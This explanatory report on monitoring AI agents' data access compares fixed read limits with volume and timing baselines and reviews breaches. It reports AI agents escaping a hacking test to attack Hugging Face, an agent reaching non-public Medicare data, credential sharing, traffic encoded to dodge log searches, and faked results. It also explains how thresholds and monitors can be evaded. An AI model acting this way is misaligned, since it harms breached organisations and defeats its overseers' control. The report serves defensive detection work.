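A fixed limit needs no baseline, so it works from the agent's first day. The data store counts the agent's reads and refuses more once they reach the limit. A slow theft can't gradually raise this limit as it can a rolling baseline, and staff can predict exactly what will be blocked. Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv told IT Brew that if an agent tries something outside its scope, the company running it should kill it or ask someone to decide. A statistical alert rarely justifies such a firm response.

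Salesforce warns that some of its anomaly events can take hours to appear, because its systems must collect the logs and compare them with each account's history. It advises customers to handle known patterns with real-time rules that block a request or demand further proof of identity. For example, a rule can block anyone from viewing a list of more than a set number of records.

There may be little time to contain a breach. In the published sample of the fictitious Emma Martin's log, ten requests returned 2,272 rows in 1.1 seconds. A limit of 500 rows a day would have blocked her second large request, so she would have taken only 250 rows. An alert hours later could help the company recover the data or take legal action, but it couldn't prevent the copying.

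A fixed limit must be high enough to allow the busiest legitimate day, which is its main weakness. In the 14-day example, a limit of 500 files would allow the month-end work, but a thief could take more than 450 on an ordinary day without triggering an alert. The median baseline would raise an alert at a total of 49. A timing baseline could also flag a small theft at an unusual hour, which a volume limit would miss.

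Setting limits for each job reduces what a thief can do. IMDA's framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum size of the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything it doesn't allow. This suits payroll because the company knows in advance whom it will pay. The director couldn't write such a precise list for an agent that answers open-ended questions.

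In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Perplexity and two US universities, tested fixed and learned controls together against prompt injection. A language model turns the user's request into limits, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum number of messages. Past runs of similar tasks supply a list of permitted tools, along with thresholds for tool calls and for the amount of text the model processes. The researchers added the controls one at a time and measured the share of attacks that succeeded.

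| Controls in force | Attacks that succeeded, telecom tasks | Attacks that succeeded, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a learned list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also learned thresholds for activity | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Limits based on the request gave most of the protection. The learned thresholds stopped some of the remaining attacks on open-ended tasks and none on telecom tasks. The test may understate their value because it added them last, so they could only stop attacks that the other controls had missed. It didn't measure file reads, so it provides only indirect evidence about volume baselines.

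Du and colleagues' software blocks a request that breaks a fixed limit, but only pauses one that exceeds a learned threshold and asks the agent to reconsider. Each threshold is set at the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one normal run in 20 would exceed it, which is too many to block. The threshold rises by half after each pause to avoid constant interruptions. After three pauses it is 3.4 times its original level, so a persistent attacker can do more before the next pause.

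A thief with a stolen key can bypass the software, which checks only calls between the agent and its tools, so the data store itself should enforce a cap on reads. The cap should cover all agents together as well as each one, because 20 hijacked agents with a cap of 1,000 files each could take 20,000. If the count resets at midnight, a thief could read 1,000 files just before and another 1,000 just after. Counting the previous 24 hours at every read prevents this.

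## What recent breaches show about these signals

Three breaches since August 2025 have detailed public timelines and involved either an AI agent's credentials or agents that went beyond their task. The timelines record what the intruders did but not what the accounts normally did, so any judgement about whether a baseline would have raised an alert is an estimate.

### Stolen tokens for a chat agent

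Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites so that visitors can contact them, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift signed in to Salesforce with an OAuth token. In normal use, the token's activity would follow visitors' conversations.

Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how a thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 to 18 August. SC Media puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700. A baseline for a token can reveal misuse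 but not theft, so customers' Salesforce logs would have held no warning until the thief began to use the tokens.

One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published the times of the thief's requests.

| Time (UTC) | Request | Data returned | Time before the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Lists the types of record | Names only | 4 days 13 hours |
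| 13 August, 19:33 | Runs a broad query on support cases | One of the larger early responses | 3 days 16 hours |
| 14 August, 00:17 | Counts accounts, contacts and users | Three numbers | 3 days 11 hours |
| 14 August, 04:34 | Reads the history of who worked on cases | Up to 5,000 rows | 3 days 7 hours |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counts support cases | One number | 16 hours |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Exports the text of support cases | The whole set | – |

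The counting queries would barely stand out against a baseline for rows returned, because each returned a single number. A baseline for the number of queries would have done no better, since the timeline lists fewer than 20 requests before the day of the export. The two larger reads on 13 and 14 August were the best chances to catch the thief early.

Suppose the Drift account normally read 300 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 60. A z-score threshold of 3 would flag any day above 480 rows. Added to a normal day's 300 rows, the query at 04:34 on 14 August would have crossed that threshold by returning just 250 rows, a twentieth of its 5,000-row limit. If the software scored activity 24 hours later, as Salesforce's overnight monitoring of agents sometimes does, the alert would have arrived early on Friday 15 August, more than two days before the export. That would have given investigators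 a full working day to ask why an account for website chats was reading support staff's case histories.

If those reads were too small to cross the threshold, the first volume alert would have come from the export, which took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, too little time for an investigator to respond. A cap on rows or a ban on bulk exports by that account could have stopped the export.

On 14 August the thief also looked up Salesforce's request limits, which Cloudflare interprets as an attempt to avoid detection. The lookup reveals these limits but not a threshold that a customer calculates from its own logs.

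Timing would have been weaker evidence because, although the export took place on a Sunday, people visit websites on Sundays too. Matching queries to their triggers would have worked better, because no visitor's message would explain an export of every support case. That check requires both the chat agent's conversation log and Salesforce's logs. Cloudflare recommends alerts for large exports and sign-ins from unfamiliar locations, but warns that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be difficult to capture.

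Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft reported unusual activity involving Drift. That was 11 days after the thief first signed in and six days after the export. Salesloft had revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google's report doesn't give the reason for the revocation.

An alert at one company could have protected others. The campaign began as early as 8 August, four days before the thief signed in at Cloudflare. If an early victim had warned Salesloft quickly, Salesloft might have revoked every token before that sign-in. Salesforce and Salesloft were also better placed than any single customer to spot the pattern, since the activity of Drift accounts changed at hundreds of companies within 11 days.

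The thief deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs that survived. Monitoring software that counted exports from the list of jobs could have missed this one.

The thief used the token directly and didn't need the chat agent, so the case provides evidence about a stolen credential but little about how much an agent's own reads vary from day to day.

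### OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws, and the agents were looking for its answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents weren't doing routine business work, so the case is a poor guide to normal activity in a company.

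The agents ran in isolated environments. They were supposed to use an internal service, Artifactory, only to download software packages. OpenAI describes three alerts in its technical report on the incident.

| Date of alert | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under heavy use by agents | Staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July |
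| 19 July | Unusual calls related to identities | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Only the 5 July alert followed a rise in volume, and it didn't come until the service failed. Agents had gained administrator access to the service nine days earlier, on 26 June. Comparing requests with a baseline might have revealed the rise sooner, but many test runs shared one credential for the service, so ordinary package downloads could have hidden it.

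Separate credentials might not have been enough either, because a baseline for each agent could have missed activity that was obvious in the total. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour for an independent review. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That is an average of about 58 per agent over the week, or roughly eight a day.

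Query timing offered little help. Researchers had started the test runs, so every run had a valid trigger, and agents in a long test may work at any hour.

The alert that led OpenAI to the breach was based on the type of call, not on how much the agents read or when. It came six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face and concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected it to the breach only because staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved.

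OpenAI's software raised its first alert 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Staff may have found it easy to dismiss, because a network scan is unsurprising in a test of hacking skills. Signs of theft during an approved data migration are easy to dismiss for the same reason. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

After the incident, OpenAI tested another kind of check on the agents' records, a language model that reviews risky tool calls in its coding product. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI already knew these runs contained dangerous actions, so the test does not measure how many false alerts the model would cause in ordinary work.

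### A weekend attack at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face through machines that process the datasets its users upload. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day.

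| Day | Actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

These figures count the attackers' actions, not file reads. OpenAI dates the breach of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, which means much of the attackers' work on the first two days took place outside Hugging Face.

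Two-thirds of the actions fell on the weekend. Weekend activity wouldn't be unusual for the dataset machines, because people upload datasets every day of the week. Weekend use of the credentials the agents found later, such as those for the company's private network and source code, could have been more suspicious if staff normally used them on weekdays.

The amount of data taken was a less consistent signal than the number of actions. According to noze, network records rule out bulk copying from the internal database the agents read. OpenAI reports that agents also downloaded four private code repositories and one private 731-megabyte file. That file would stand out only in a count of bytes.

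Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Failed attempts return no data, so a baseline for access volume would leave them out. A separate count of failed requests would probably have risen long before the volume of data accessed did.

The agents' software also left a regular timing pattern. OpenAI says the software checked for new instructions every five seconds on each machine the agents controlled, or 17,280 times a day if it ran without a break. A test for evenly spaced requests could have found this pattern at any hour, although ordinary programs can produce similar ones.

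By noze's account, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their traffic. The encoding would not have made request counts or times any less accurate.

Published accounts differ on how well Hugging Face's monitoring worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says that the correlation between signals revealed the breach. According to the noze summary of the later technical timeline, several systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them and the alerts' priority had not risen as it should have.

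Both accounts could be true if the connection came only near the end. According to OpenAI, its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, and Hugging Face's security team had cut off the attackers' network access by 13 July. Detection and the initial response took about two days, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that slow paging was part of the problem.

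Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a review of the incident that Hugging Face's team checked, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that the early probes were each too weak to prompt staff to investigate. Adding up weak signals is meant to solve this problem, but the software must first link them. Hugging Face says the attack came from a swarm of short-lived environments, which would have scattered the evidence across many apparent sources.

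### A research agent on a Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026 involved far less activity. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. It was supposed to find public statistics. SC Media's *OpenAI agent accessed Australian government website* reports that the run was an internal evaluation, so this agent wasn't doing a customer's work either.

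Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 am and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to a Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the service, that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

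OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal didn't hold any (Hindustan Times, *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal*). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

How the agent got in is partly disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that archived code from the website directed visitors to an address that required no sign-in, so the agent might have followed the site's directions. But the tabled documents show that Services Australia later confirmed a vulnerability, and creating a test file goes further than following a link. Either way, the incident was a breach because the agent reached data that its owner hadn't meant to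 share.

A baseline at Services Australia would have had little data to draw on, because the agent used no account and the portal couldn't check its history. The portal could only have compared the visit with its total traffic. If it receives an average of one visit every two hours at night, the Poisson model gives a 39% chance of at least one visit between 4 am and 5 am, so a single visit at that time would not be unusual.

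OpenAI could identify the agent, but file-access volume and query timing would also have been weak signals for it, because a research agent has no typical number of pages to read and the run had a genuine trigger. The order of events was more useful evidence, because the agent met refusals and then obtained non-public files. The refusal at the health institute and the breach at Services Australia occurred on separate government systems, so only OpenAI's record of the run was likely to contain both.

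According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI found the activity on 11 August, 53 days after the breach, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the portal's owner, on 10 September. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, 84 days after the breach.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach. The government accepted the 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November but didn't release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

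OpenAI now monitors its models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in an unexpected way. An executive told an Australian parliamentary committee that this monitoring had allowed the company to report another improper access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, Infobae reports.

### Breaches that leave both signals unchanged

Some breaches are too small for baselines of volume or timing to detect. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent used a credential that another agent had shared and read ten protected rows from a dataset. A server that supplies data to the public could return ten rows in an ordinary request, so neither the number of rows nor the time of the request would distinguish this read from normal use.

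The same is true inside a company. Suppose a manager asks a personnel agent at 11 am for a colleague's medical file. Even if the agent's daily volume were as steady as in the earlier examples, at about 41 files a day, a threshold low enough to catch one extra file would flag about a third of normal days. A cumulative-sum test wouldn't catch the request either, because the manager makes it only once.

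Detecting this read requires information about the file and the request. The software might check whether the agent has opened a medical file for this manager before, or whether a personnel case explains the request. If the manager routinely handles such files, the read could pass even those checks, and the company might learn of the breach only from the colleague.

Lee recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and systems, because no legitimate task should touch them. He says agents struggle to tell them from real ones. A decoy can expose a theft without any baseline, but the chance of detection also depends on how many files the thief opens. If a folder of 2,000 files contains 20 decoys, a thief who opens 100 files at random has about a 64% chance of opening at least one decoy, while one who opens a single file at random has a 1% chance. A thief who already knows which file to take will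 avoid them all. Legitimate jobs that read every file, such as rebuilding a search index, would also set off the alert unless the team made an exception.

### Why known breaches are a biased sample

Known incidents can make volume and timing look more useful than they are, because a breach that changes neither is less likely to be discovered. Suppose thieves commit 100 bulk thefts and 100 thefts of a single file, and companies discover 80 of the bulk thefts but only five of the others. Bulk copying would then account for 94% of known thefts but only half of all thefts.

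Public breach reports can also understate how often baselines work. If an alert stops a thief after 50 files, the company may not have to disclose the incident, and in that case the success never enters the public record. The Drift, Hugging Face and Medicare cases all became public after an intruder had taken data, so they can't show how often a baseline prevents a loss.

Discovery also depends on whether a company searches its old records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of conversation records after the same attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae. A company that never searches will report fewer incidents, whether or not its agents behave better.

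METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such events systematically. The total combines breaches with other misconduct and leaves out the number of runs without an incident, so it can't be used to calculate the breach rate needed to determine an alert's precision.

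The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time. Such a rule could make public more of the breaches that companies discover, but not those they fail to notice.
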